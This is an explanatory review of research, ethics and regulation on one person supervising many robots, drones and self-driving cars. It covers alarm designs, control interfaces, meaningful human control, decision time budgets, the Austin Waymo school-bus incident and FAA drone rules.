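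In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, and another had a panel that showed every failed robot. In the remaining session, the display showed only the earliest failure, then the next once the person had dealt with it. All the failures were equally difficult, so the researchers expected the single alarm to work as well as the full panel.

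People using the full panel responded sooner. With the full panel, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds for the supervisor to select them, compared with 1,120 seconds with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms, although only the difference between the full panel and no alarms was statistically clear. When a victim came into a robot's view, people also selected that robot sooner with the full panel than with single alarms.

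The second experiment had another 30 people, eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to fix. This time the single alarm sometimes showed the quickest job first, which in theory gets the most jobs done.

| Alarms on display | Failures resolved | Victims missed | False reports of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 17.8 | 15 | 1.1 |
| One at a time, shortest job first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
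| One at a time, first come, first served | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

Handling the shortest job first was probably better than first come, first served for resolving failures, but no better than letting people choose. People missed fewer victims with the single alarms, perhaps because they spent less effort choosing robots. They also found the full panel more frustrating to use.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch tasks less efficiently when they did not choose the switch themselves. A single alarm can also send the supervisor to a distant part of the building without any information about the other robots. Someone who sees all the alarms can pick a robot near the last one and reuse what they know about the area. But choosing among eight robots is fairly easy, and the researchers think software might do better than people when the choice is harder.

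### Making each intervention quicker

Shorter interventions let one person supervise more robots. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to guide self-driving cars through road works on a simulated motorway. People could draw a path by dragging the mouse, place a series of waypoints, or choose one of up to three paths suggested by the car. With all three methods, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

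The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They could guide only one car at a time but could watch a second at the side of the screen. The table shows the average results for each method. Lower scores are better for workload and straying from the middle of the lane, and higher scores are better for usability.

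| Method | Fewest inputs per car | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) | Lane deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a path | 10 | 9.7 | 58 | 130 |
| Placing waypoints | 7 | 8.0 | 65 | 132 |
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 | 96 |

Cars also waited the least when participants chose from suggested paths. They waited the longest when participants drew the paths, and the number of cars that participants failed to get through in time rose steeply when there were four cars.

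Participants could handle several requests at once, but doing so made the job harder with every method. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The lane deviation score was 100 with one request and between 117 and 134 with more. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They also write that participants were most satisfied with two, but lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and the score was lower with one request than with two.

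The limit of three applies to simultaneous requests, so one supervisor might look after dozens of cars if they rarely need help. The experiment left out signal delay and long shifts, which would probably lower the limit.

The fastest method, choosing a path the car suggests, works only when the car has a good path to suggest. It always had one in the experiment, but a real car may request help because it cannot find one. The researchers therefore recommend suggested paths as the normal method and waypoints as a backup. Using the backup would reduce the time saved. If choosing a path took 20 seconds, placing waypoints took 90, and one request in five needed waypoints, the average request would take 34 seconds.

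### Putting the whole fleet on a virtual table

Better displays could help supervisors understand a robot's situation faster. Xu and colleagues designed FleetScape to do this. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the buildings and drones, set in the room like a table. The model shows where each drone is heading and which walls it has already scanned. A flat map and a list of the drones' conditions float beside it. Because everything appears in one place, the pilot spends less effort matching a camera picture to a position on a map.

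The pilot can select a drone on the table and then fly it by hand or give it a new route. In an early version, the table's display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone, rotated to match its heading and followed it. Pilots switched between drones faster but lost track of the wider mission, so the researchers replaced this with a gentler zoom.

In the user study, the six pilots kept a fairly good grasp of the mission's progress as the fleet grew. Their average score fell only from 0.76 with five drones to 0.70 with 15. Within that score, they became better at identifying which buildings had drones at work but worse at counting the buildings with finished walls. Their awareness of the drones' condition fell much more, almost entirely between five and ten drones. On the ten-point scale, their workload rose from 4.2 with five drones to 6.3 with 15.

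Crowding on the display was part of the problem. Pilots had trouble selecting moving drones in busy areas and sometimes had to use the list instead. One pilot switched off the scanned surfaces to reduce clutter. Two suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that a pilot could monitor and direct each group as a unit, much as the commanders at Fort Campbell did with plays.

Xu and colleagues did not compare the table with ordinary screens, so their study cannot show that the table raised the number of drones a pilot can supervise. The missions lasted only seven minutes and had no signal delay. A fairer test would have the same pilots supervise the same fleets with each type of display.

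Designers might also adapt displays to individual supervisors. Attune, the eye-tracking tool, could identify which camera feeds a supervisor tends to neglect, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet used its results to change a display or a robot's behaviour.

### Sharing robots among several supervisors

Pooling requests shortens the average wait, but people who share robots also have to coordinate. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) tested this with 16 people working alone and 16 pairs. Participants used six robots to search simulated buildings for bombs, and some also had eight mine-clearing robots.

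With only the bomb-searching robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes and pairs found 7.1, only 42% more. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to task saturation, since there were only five buildings to search. With both types of robot, people working alone cleared 28 mines and pairs cleared 30.5. Most of the mines were near the doors of the buildings, and the rest were harder to find and less important. The researchers call this task diffusion, where the remaining work becomes harder and less relevant as people go on.

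The experiment let both people give orders to the same robot, which followed the most recent order, so one person could override the other. It did not measure the opposite problem, in which each person leaves a job to the other and nobody does it, and "task diffusion" does not refer to that problem.

Pairs also benefited from dividing the work. In many pairs, one person concentrated on the mines while the other searched for bombs. Pairs that shared the mine-clearing robots more unequally tended to find more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but how they divided the bomb-searching robots made no difference.

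The clearest benefit of working in pairs was spare capacity. Among people who had both types of robot, those in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than those working alone, and felt 27% less time pressure. Each person in a pair also controlled at least 35% fewer robots.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to estimate the benefit of spare capacity. A supervisor who could manage up to ten robots got better results from the team by using only half of that capacity. Two supervisors with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% from the pair's results to account for communication between them.

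This result depends heavily on the model. With the chosen settings, a robot that gets only the minimum attention never exceeds a tenth of its best performance, so extra attention can help a lot. A robot that already works well by itself would gain less. The finding also supports giving each person fewer robots than the maximum, not raising the limit.

#### Seeing the same picture

How supervisors share information also affects how well they coordinate. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs carried out a rescue in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person in each pair flew a drone and the other drove a ground robot with an arm.

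| Arrangement | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 293 seconds |
| Separate locations, shared display | 352 seconds |
| Same room, separate displays | 385 seconds |

Pairs in the same room with a shared display also had the fewest collisions. Among pairs with a shared display, workload was 38 on a 100-point scale for those in the same room and 58 for those apart. Each person controlled only one robot, so the experiment measures the difficulty of coordinating, not how many robots a pair can supervise. A company that spreads its supervisors across several cities to improve pooling may make it somewhat harder for them to coordinate.

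#### Sending each problem to the right person

Software can also choose who should help. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this with a robot that collected medicines from shelves. One person was in the room with the robot, another worked remotely, and both solved Sudoku puzzles when they were not helping the robot. For each failure, the software compared the physical effort, thinking and speed required with what it had learned about the two people. It also considered how long each had already spent on repairs.

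With ten pairs of participants, the share of failures fixed in time rose from 69% under random assignment to 85%. The robot spent less time out of action, and the gap between the two people's total repair times shrank from 132 to 34 seconds. But random assignment is a weak comparison, because it can give the remote person a repair that requires lifting an object only someone in the room can lift. A simple rule that gave such repairs to the person in the room might achieve much of the improvement. Genua and colleagues also assume that the software can recognise every type of failure, and they do not account for fatigue.

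#### Adjusting the number of robots

In principle, a company could go further and move robots to another supervisor whenever someone's workload gets too high, but that requires a reliable measure of workload. The sensors at Fort Campbell, for example, did not measure visual workload, and Genua and colleagues' software counts only the time spent on repairs, not the effort of watching.

Transferring robots to another supervisor can also cause problems. In one of the experiments by Hunt and colleagues, people became less accurate when a swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones, which suggests adding robots a few at a time. The new supervisor also has to learn each robot's situation. If a blackout overloads every supervisor at once, none of them can take on more robots.

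### When software chooses what the supervisor sees

Several of these remedies work by showing the supervisor less. Single alarms hide the other failures, FleetAgent directs attention away from cars with low ratings, and FleetScape hides the drones outside the part of the table in view. The software therefore makes the first selection of what matters. If it wrongly rates a car as safe, no alarm sounds and the supervisor has no reason to look, and complacency makes the mistake even harder to catch. The company may learn of it only after a crash or a complaint.

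The filter may also miss what the robot misses. FleetAgent receives only what the car has detected, so a dangerous plan can look safe. Software that analyzed the camera images directly would be more independent, but the car would have to send far more data.

The main reply to this objection is that unaided supervisors miss more. Alerts helped Porat and colleagues' drone operators notice route deviations far sooner, and warnings helped the ferry supervisors studied by Cheng and colleagues take control in time. In the first experiment by Lewis and colleagues, people were slowest to reach failed robots when they had no alarms. People with the full panel were also quicker to select robots that had found victims than people without alarms, even though no alarm ever signaled a victim.

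But whenever alarms were in use in that experiment, every robot failure set one off, so it could not show what happens when the software misses a failure. Porat and colleagues came closer to testing this with their intermediate display, which gave no warning of route deviations. Operators spotted the deviations about as slowly as they did with no warnings at all, so the partial alarms did not make them noticeably slower. However, only a few operators took part.

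Whether a filter helps depends on how many problems it flags and how many of the others people still notice. Suppose 100 serious problems occur and an unaided supervisor notices 60. A filter that flags 90 is better than no filter even if the supervisor misses the rest, but one that flags 50 is worse if the supervisor comes to trust it and notices only five of the others. Developers can use recordings to measure the share of problems a filter flags, but they need experiments with people to measure how many of the rest supervisors notice.

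Such an experiment would compare supervisors who watch the robots unaided, those who use the filter, and those who use the filter but also regularly check a few robots at random. The researchers would stage rare problems over full shifts, including some they know the filter misses, and count how many the supervisors caught in time. They would also need to repeat the comparison with different numbers of robots, because unaided supervision might well be better with five robots and much worse with 50.

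A company could check a working fleet by having staff review random recordings of robots that the software did not flag, but it would need a great many recordings. If staff reviewed 1,000 random minutes and found no missed problems, the true rate could still be as high as about three in every 1,000 minutes. A fleet that produces 100,000 unflagged minutes a day could then have up to about 300 missed problems daily.

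## When is a human's supervision of many robots meaningful?

Writers on human control call supervision effective or meaningful only if the supervisor can change what the robots do, because a supervisor can be on duty when an accident happens and still have no way to prevent it. Much of this thinking began in the debate about autonomous weapons, but the same questions apply to robotaxis and delivery robots.

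### What the supervisor needs

For a supervisor to have meaningful control over a robot's decision, five things have to be true:

- The supervisor learns of the decision early enough to act.
- The supervisor has enough information about the situation.
- The supervisor understands that information, including what each possible answer would lead to.
- The supervisor has the authority and the technical means to change the outcome.
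- Other people can fairly hold the supervisor responsible for the result.

Whether it is fair to hold a supervisor responsible depends on the rest of the list, since it makes little sense to blame someone for a problem they could not have known about or changed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make this link explicit in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They propose four conditions, which the table applies to one supervisor with 20 robots.

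| Condition | Meaning | How it can fail with 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The supervisor can change the outcome | The answer arrives after the robot has acted |
| Epistemic access | The supervisor knows enough about the situation and the possible actions | The supervisor has one camera picture and last looked at that robot an hour ago |
| Self-control | The supervisor can pay attention, choose an action and carry it out | After hours without an incident, the supervisor's mind has wandered |
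| Fitting intentions | The supervisor wants to reduce the risk | The company rewards fast answers, so the supervisor tries to clear the queue |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Oversight is effective when the supervisor has this responsibility and also intends to do the job properly. A supervisor with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, has no causal power. A fast decision can still be meaningful. Someone who hits a working stop button by reflex, just before a factory robot would injure a colleague, still counts as effective.

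The conditions can also conflict. Supervisors who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report each time they overrule a robot, they may let a doubtful plan through to avoid filing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the same four conditions to job quality and suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

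### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider everyone who designs, deploys and uses the system, not just the supervisor. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The test is what the system would do in different circumstances. In one example, software sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a delivery robot that stops only at the crossings on its map fails the test when people cross elsewhere, even if it has never hit anyone.

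The reasons can come from designers or lawmakers rather than the supervisor, so a robot can satisfy the tracking condition while nobody is watching it. A fleet can also fail the condition under supervision. Suppose a supervisor wants all 20 robots to make way for ambulances, but is helping one robot when an ambulance reaches another. The second robot will make way only if its software already recognises ambulances. As the fleet grows, the software has to do more of the tracking, because the supervisor can add judgment only where there is time.

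Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of an accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Likewise, responsibility for a robot's accident may trace back to the manager who gave one supervisor 20 robots, knowing that the job called for five.

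The tracing condition can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose an engineer knows that the robots mistake glass doors for open passages, but assumes that supervisors will catch the error and take responsibility for it. The supervisors accept that responsibility, but nobody has told them about the doors. The condition fails because no one both knows about the error and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

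They also argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. For a fleet supervisor, this could mean learning before a shift how many robots they will supervise, which problems set off an alarm and how long a robot will wait for an answer. The check is of little use if the supervisor cannot refuse an unsafe workload.

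Both conditions require judgment, because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. A system that meets both conditions is also not necessarily good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and is then clearly to blame.

### A time budget for decisions

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) refers to people who have to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A fleet of robots can easily reach that point. If one supervisor has 20 robots and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the supervisor faces 120 decisions an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each with no breaks.

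A supervisor needs part of the 30 seconds to find out what is happening. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts in self-driving cars, cites earlier findings that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds to understand a situation after the car signals them to take over, and may need up to 20 seconds to estimate the speeds of surrounding vehicles. These drivers were sitting in the car, so the figures are only a rough guide to remote work. A remote supervisor may need longer to understand an unfamiliar street, or much less time to answer a simple question.

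If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the traffic, ten remain for deciding and replying. Applying the 70% ceiling on workload that Cummings and Mitchell cite cuts the total to 21 seconds per decision, which leaves just one. The same ceiling gives a limit on the number of robots:

robots per supervisor = 0.7 × time between one robot's decisions / time per decision

The table shows the result for robots that each raise a decision every ten minutes.

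| Time for a careful decision | Robots per supervisor |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 42 |
| 30 seconds | 14 |
| 1 minute | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 1 |

These limits don't account for the clusters of requests that make robots queue, and they are based on an average supervisor. In the road-works experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants with four simultaneous requests differed widely in how long they left cars waiting. A ratio of robots to supervisors that suits the average person may leave a slower one with no time to think.

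Supervisors can spend less time on easy decisions to leave more for the others. If 90 of the 120 decisions are routine and take ten seconds each, they use 15 minutes, which leaves 90 seconds for each of the other 30. But this works only if the supervisor can tell within a few seconds which decisions are routine, and a dangerous request may look just like the 50 harmless ones before it. This schedule also leaves no time for robots that have not sent a request.

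### When no answer comes

If careful decisions take two minutes each, a supervisor who works without a break can make 30 of the 120 decisions in an hour. In the other 90 cases, the robots follow their default response for when nobody answers, so whoever programmed that response has decided three times as many cases as the supervisor.

Suppose each robot's own plan is right 98% of the time. If the robots go ahead without an answer, they will carry out about two wrong plans an hour. If they wait, 90 robots an hour will be held up, about 88 of them unnecessarily. The better default depends on how much harm a wrong action or a delay would cause.

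For weapons, it matters a great deal whether the supervisor can veto an attack or must approve it. The most advanced software in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation fired unless the supervisor vetoed the attack within 30 seconds. A supervisor who spent those 30 seconds on another drone would have let the attack proceed without considering it. If the software had required approval, the lack of a response would have stopped the attack. The person, display and available time would be the same under either rule, but only the approval rule guarantees that someone has at least responded before the weapon fires.

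*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a US military directive of the time under which a weapon was supposed to seek more human input or end an attack if it could not complete the attack in line with its operator's intentions. This rule does not help when the software wrongly classifies an attack as consistent with those intentions.

Robotaxis usually stop somewhere safe if a human does not answer in time, as several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Stopping can cause harm, but it gives people time to correct a mistake. An outsider judging how much control a supervisor really has needs to know what the robots do when no answer comes, as well as the ratio of robots to people.

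### The school bus in Austin

A human answer can also make the outcome worse than the default. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required other drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

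1. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

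There was no crash. The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right question, and the agent answered while the bus was still there. Without a reply, the car might have stayed where it was. An agent can therefore answer in time but incorrectly, and the car may act on that answer.

The preliminary report does not show that the agent was overloaded. The NTSB is still investigating the cause and has not published how busy the agent was, how long the answer took or what the agent could see. Before the preliminary report appeared, self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman estimated that a final one would take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). He also warned against guessing the cause in the meantime.

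The problem is not limited to agents' answers. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator wants to know whether an earlier software update fixed the fault. Most incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

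One possible safeguard is to require more evidence for a risky answer than for a safe one. For example, a single agent could tell the car to stay stopped, but two would have to agree before it passed a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 200 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake. The second check would also take another agent's time, so it makes sense only for questions where a wrong answer could be serious.

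### Who takes the blame

Some critics argue that supervision at high robot-to-operator ratios is nominal and mainly provides someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of a complex system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. In her account, the nearest worker becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

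One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with a filter.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and the driver faced possible criminal charges.

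A remote supervisor could easily end up in the same position. If a delivery robot injures someone while its supervisor is busy with the other 19, the company can truthfully say that a trained person was in charge. Elish expects that blame is most likely to be misplaced just after a highly publicised accident, particularly if the operator knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

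Her examples show that this can happen, but they don't establish how often. She also describes a case in which it did not happen. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the operators had no way of knowing, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. In the Austin case, officials have so far focused mainly on Waymo and its software. Senator Markey's office did question the agent's qualifications, but it also asked why the car followed the advice.

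*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when they supervise delivery drones and software limits their choices. In the experiment, 274 participants watched simulated flights, each of which ran into trouble. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, software blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

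People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but did not hold the developer more responsible. They could reject the action, but that would not have saved the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard this as a pseudo-choice. People in all the groups rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The group with one available action also made the most accurate decisions, while those with two or four did no better than those with all six. The software therefore improved safety only when it left people nothing meaningful to decide, which calls into question the purpose of having them there. The participants were novices in a simulation, and people can feel less responsible without being less responsible. But the result suggests that a supervisor who only confirms the software's choice may not feel responsible for it.

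Such a supervisor can still be useful, despite the argument about blame. Someone who catches half of a fleet's errors prevents harm, although it would be unfair to punish them for the half they had no time to see. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that organisations record what the operator knew at the time as well as the outcome. Reviewers could then distinguish overload from a deliberate breach of the rules or a reasonable disagreement about what the rules should be.

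### Control set in advance

People can also exercise control before the robots set out, through design, testing and limits on the mission. A company might restrict a delivery robot to walking speed, to streets it has tested and to crossings with signals, and program it to stop whenever it touches something. These limits apply to all the robots at once, however busy the supervisor is. Changing the surroundings can help too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot yet deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians.

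Limits set in advance can provide most of the control a delivery robot needs, because a slow, light robot can usually do only modest damage and the company can tighten the rules after a mistake. A supervisor is still useful when the limits do not fit the situation, for instance when a robot has stopped as programmed but is blocking someone in a wheelchair.

The military version of this argument is more controversial. Legal scholar Roorda argues that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow NATO's procedures for selecting targets, even if nobody supervises the attack itself. Others, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

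Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the action in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before launching such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the laws of war where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off immediately. A commander who misjudges these matters may approve the mission without understanding it, in which case the tracing condition fails.

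The situation may also change after the commander has set the limits. Suppose a commander allows a swarm to attack vehicles in a certain area for one hour, after checking that no civilians are there. Ten minutes later, a bus full of refugees enters. Unless the drones can recognise it or the commander can call them off, they may attack it during the remaining 50 minutes. If the permission expired every five minutes and required a fresh check, the danger would last five minutes at most, provided the check revealed the bus. The commander would then have to make 12 checks an hour. If the link failed, the permission would lapse and the drones would hold their fire.

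### Help instead of oversight

Robotaxi companies tend to reject the idea that their remote staff oversee the cars. Waymo says its staff advise the cars rather than control them. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the practice, likens it to air traffic control and points out that the car can refuse guidance and remain in a safe state. On this view, a high ratio of cars to people is a sign of good software, and a slow answer delays the car but does not make it less safe.

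The comparison with air traffic control is less reassuring than it sounds, because a controller's mistake can contribute to a collision even though the pilot does the flying. The argument also requires the robot to recognise when it needs help, remain safe while it waits and reject bad advice. In Austin, the car recognised its uncertainty and waited safely, but then acted on bad advice. In the San Francisco blackout, cars that waited for an answer blocked traffic.

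Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues for judging a robotaxi and its remote assistant by whether they are acceptably safe together. This is a better test than the assistant's job title because it counts harm from a wrong answer as well as harm from a robot failing to request help when it should. A delivery robot could well pass with only occasional help from its supervisor if it moves slowly, waits out of people's way and rarely makes a dangerous mistake by itself.

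An armed swarm is different because a drone may assign full confidence to the wrong target and so never request help. Even when the target is correct, someone has to decide whether the attack is justified by weighing the military benefit against the likely harm to civilians. Nobody can reverse that decision after the weapon has hit, whereas a stopped delivery robot can start again a minute later.

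Requiring human approval for each attack is therefore easier to justify for a swarm, but the operator must have time to judge each one. The US government has argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment, even with full technical control over the weapon. Commands to a whole group make this problem worse, because a commander who spends 30 seconds approving ten attacks together spends an average of three seconds on each.

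A commander can approve each attack without limiting the size of the swarm. If judging an attack takes five minutes, the 70% ceiling allows about eight attacks an hour, whether the swarm has ten drones or 200. The other drones can search, relay messages or fly home without taking up that time. Armed forces may resist approving each attack because speed gives them an advantage. Their case is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, which have nobody on board and can leave only seconds to respond. Strict limits set in advance may then offer more control than a person who has no time to think.

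## What do laws and regulators require of people who supervise many robots?

Few laws limit how many robots one person may supervise. More often, a regulator approves a number for a particular company, or requires safe supervision and leaves the company to work out how many robots that allows. American drone regulation includes all three approaches. Rules for driverless cars tend to focus on what remote staff must do and rarely on how many cars each person may supervise.

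### One drone per person

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the strictest cap. Part 107, its rule for drones under 55 pounds, bars anyone from piloting or acting as visual observer for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time" (eCFR's *Part 107* (2016)). A company that uses observers therefore needs two pilots and two observers to fly two drones at once.

In its 2016 explanation of the cap, reproduced by Rupprecht Law, the FAA said pilots and observers have to keep track of the drone and the airspace around it by eye to avoid mid-air collisions. Some commenters objected that new consoles already let one person control several drones safely. The FAA's reasoning fits a pilot who watches the drone directly better than one who sits at a screen while software keeps the drones away from other aircraft.

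The FAA can waive the cap for an operation that "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's conditions. The applicant must describe the operation in full and explain why it would be safe. The drone maker Skydio says in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that such waivers let one pilot operate up to four of its drones. University researchers have also flown swarms under a waiver. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the agency has started using artificial intelligence to process Part 107 waivers faster and with less labour.

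The FAA does not waive the line-of-sight rule for drones that carry other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies can instead operate as air carriers, with exemptions that the FAA issues to each company.

### Ratios approved company by company

In September 2024, Wing had permission for one pilot to oversee up to 16 drones, according to researchers who visited the company for NEDO (2025), a Japanese government agency that funds new technology. Wing was still using visual observers, though it planned to stop within weeks. The 1:16 ratio therefore left out some of the people keeping the flights safe.

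A company can raise its ratio of robots to supervisors by passing tests. Amazon's June 2024 exemption has 102 conditions, which include FAA-approved training. They also require FAA tests before the company gives each pilot more drones. NEDO reports that applicants must show in desk-based trials that workload and risk stay within set limits before they move on to real operations.

A study by Anzen Unmanned, which the FAA published, shows how a company might justify a number. Anzen worked with security drones and used a method called timeline analysis:

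1. List every task in a flight, in normal conditions and in emergencies, and decide whether a person or the software does it.
2. Place the tasks on a timeline.
3. Combine the timelines of several drones and look for clashes, such as an emergency on one drone while another needs attention.
4. Check whether the crew can meet every safety deadline, how busy each person is, and whether the plan survives delays and surprises.

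The analysis gave a limit of six drones per pilot. Anzen then had seven pilots with different levels of experience handle six simulated drones in 26 scenarios, including lost links, a failed monitor and a pilot who could no longer work. An unexpected aircraft added to the pilots' workload when it coincided with a planned event, but they coped. Anzen's crews had a second person who monitored one or more pilots and could take over, so this ratio, too, doesn't count everyone supervising the drones.

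Anzen warned that its limit depends heavily on the automation and the job, which helps to explain why Wing could have 16 drones per pilot and Anzen only six. Wing has questioned whether a ratio makes sense at all. Its pilots mostly act on a whole area, for example by pausing every flight there, while each drone handles its own problems. It therefore told a NASA working group that regulators should consider the area each pilot covers. Adams and colleagues' simulator study gives this some support, because workload stayed normal with 76 drones in the air. But Wing's pilots can also order a single drone to land, and a limit based on area would not account for how many drones might need that order at once.

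### Duties without a number

The FAA wants to replace many individual approvals with a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. It published a proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. The review was still going on as of 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text was not public when it went for review (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the details below come from the proposal and may change.

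The proposal divides the pilot's responsibilities between two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Flight coordinators "directly oversee aircraft operations and intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary", according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Neither role requires a pilot's certificate.

The FAA's proposed rule sets no fixed limit on how many drones a coordinator may supervise. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), Section 108.210(b) would bar companies from assigning a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones "on a case-by-case basis". The manufacturer's manual would also have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators, according to Pilot Institute, a drone training company.

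The reference to emergencies stops a company from basing its ratio on a quiet hour. But a coordinator who can handle one failing drone may not cope with five that fly into the same storm, so the FAA would still have to decide which emergencies count. The manufacturer's ratio is a useful starting point, since the manufacturer should know how often its drones need help. However, the manufacturer does not know each customer's mission, and a high ratio helps it sell drones.

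The proposal would limit a company with a basic permit to 100 active drones for deliveries, 25 for surveying or 10 for farming. These limits apply to the company as a whole, so they do not prevent it from assigning most of its drones to one coordinator. Companies with larger fleets would need an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA scrutiny.

#### Controls and training

The proposal also gives the coordinator only limited control of the drone, which keeps itself stable and on course. The FAA calls this simplified user interaction. Anzen's interface shows how it could work. Its pilots had five commands: return, brake, avoid, land and deploy the parachute. A short list makes interventions quick, but leaves the supervisor with few options when none of the commands fits the problem.

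In *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the University of Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab objects that the proposal seems to assume almost complete autonomy. The lab argues that in rescue work, a pilot often has to work with the software and make critical adjustments during the flight. It wants the final rule to cover this kind of shared control too.

Under the proposal, coordinators would need five hours' experience with the model of drone they oversee and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. DroneXL (2025) reports Pilot Institute's complaint that the proposal has no standard for coordinators comparable to the one for flight dispatchers in crewed aviation, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training. Five hours is not long to practise rare emergencies, although Pilot Institute has a commercial interest in training requirements and dispatchers do a different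 job. Limits on working hours help with fatigue but do little to keep a coordinator alert during a quiet shift.

#### Drone rules elsewhere

Other regulators have done less. NEDO found no requirements in Japan specifically for flying several drones at once, and no discussion of the subject at the International Civil Aviation Organization as of February 2025. Britain's 2024 plan for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight covers one pilot per drone and leaves several drones per pilot for later.

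JARUS, an international group that drafts recommended drone rules, has published guidance on flying several drones at once. As automation increases, the group recommends stricter safety standards for automated functions and lower requirements for the crew's interface, which makes sense if people have less to do. However, a supervisor who rarely intervenes may need a better display, because experiments described by Arholm found that people tend to miss the failures of reliable automation.

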